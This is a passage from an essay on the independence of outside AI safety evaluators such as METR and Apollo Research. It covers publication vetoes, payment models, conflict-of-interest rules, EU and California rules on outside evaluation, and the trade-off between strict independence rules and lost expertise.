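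METR's review reports no conflicts of interest among METR's staff, but an appendix discloses that Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review, which may matter more. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove any text, and METR wants future agreements to let developers remove only sensitive details. Anthropic had also allowed METR to tell the public that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if it never appeared.

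The published criticism is good evidence that METR will disagree with a developer, but weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do with a much worse finding. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, so Anthropic could tolerate some complaints about how it had reached that conclusion.

METR dropped two criticisms from its updated review because Anthropic, which had seen drafts, planned to correct its own report. The appendix describes both criticisms. Without that record, readers could not tell whether METR dropped them because Anthropic fixed the problems or because Anthropic complained.

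These terms are much better than METR's first ones. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to publish its findings. It later wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model. OpenAI had not let METR test the released version of GPT-4, or fine-tune the model (train it further) to see what it could do.

### Evaluators that take developers' money

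Apollo Research, another evaluator, takes the opposite approach to payment. In Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, and that it generally asks developers for the market rate. It has four rules:

- It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome.
- Outside its contracts, it accepts no miscellaneous grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
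- Anyone with a financial interest in the organization under evaluation must stay out of that evaluation.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

One advantage of Apollo's approach is that a contract puts a price on the work, while the value of METR's free tokens is not public. Contract income also makes Apollo less dependent on donors, who may own shares in developers. But a developer can decline to hire Apollo again. The ban on outcome-based pay prevents bonuses for good results, but researchers may still worry about the next contract, as Gujarat's auditors did before the reform.

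Paul Christiano's recusal at the US government's model-testing centre covers every developer's models. Apollo's rule, as published, is narrower. Someone at Apollo who owned shares in OpenAI would apparently have to stay out of evaluations of OpenAI but could still test Anthropic's models.

Rating groups that work from public documents need less from developers, but they still have to choose criteria and weights. SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The essay gets some details wrong, so this claim needs checking. If the claim is right, SaferAI could quickly fix the problem by publishing a list of its donors' and advisers' stakes in the companies it rates.

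### What codes and laws require

Public rules on AI have so far dealt more with the use of outside evaluators than with who should choose them. Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, but they appoint these evaluators themselves. They may skip the outside evaluation if a model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator.

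California's SB 53, as signed by Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. A stricter California bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly independent audits. That bill also drew attention to Dan Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so they may choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors should check.

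The companies will hire the auditors themselves, as Gujarat's plants did. In American accounting, Sarbanes-Oxley partly addresses this problem by having a committee of independent directors hire a listed company's auditor, instead of the managers whose work is under review, though the company still pays. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

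### How much expertise would strict rules cost?

Many evaluators have worked at developers or have friends there, so strict independence rules could exclude the people best able to find a dangerous flaw. Evaluators also have ties to each other. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Redwood sent to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, now appears on METR's list of technical staff. If Redwood had to repeat some of METR's tests, it might be checking the work of its own former chief scientist.

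The objection is much stronger against some rules than others. Suppose an evaluator with 20 researchers is about to test developer A's new model. Nine of the researchers used to work at a developer. Four of those nine left A within the past three years, and two of those four helped build an early version of the model. Three of the 20 own shares in A.

| Rule | Researchers it excludes |
|---|---|
| No former employees of any developer | 9 of 20 |
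| Three-year cooling-off period for A's former staff | 4 of 20 |
| No shareholders in A | 3 of 20, or none if they sell |
| No testing of a model you helped to build | 2 of 20 |
| A common fund pays, and A cannot veto publication | None |

The ban on former employees would nearly halve the team, and there is little evidence that it would make the findings more honest. A common fund, random assignment and repeated tests would exclude nobody, and a common fund was part of the package that worked in Gujarat. But repeating tests takes extra staff time, and random assignment needs several capable evaluators.

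An evaluator can usually require its staff to sell their shares in AI developers without losing much expertise. Selling can be difficult while a developer is privately owned, because staff may need its permission. Until they can sell, they could stay out of evaluations of that company and its closest competitors. A cooling-off period makes more sense for the person who signs the final report than for every engineer who runs a test, since an evaluator needs only one signatory.

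A common fund requires a law or cooperation between several companies, but a single developer can give up its veto over publication while keeping a right to remove trade secrets and dangerous technical details. If it also let the evaluator mark each removal, readers could see how much was missing.
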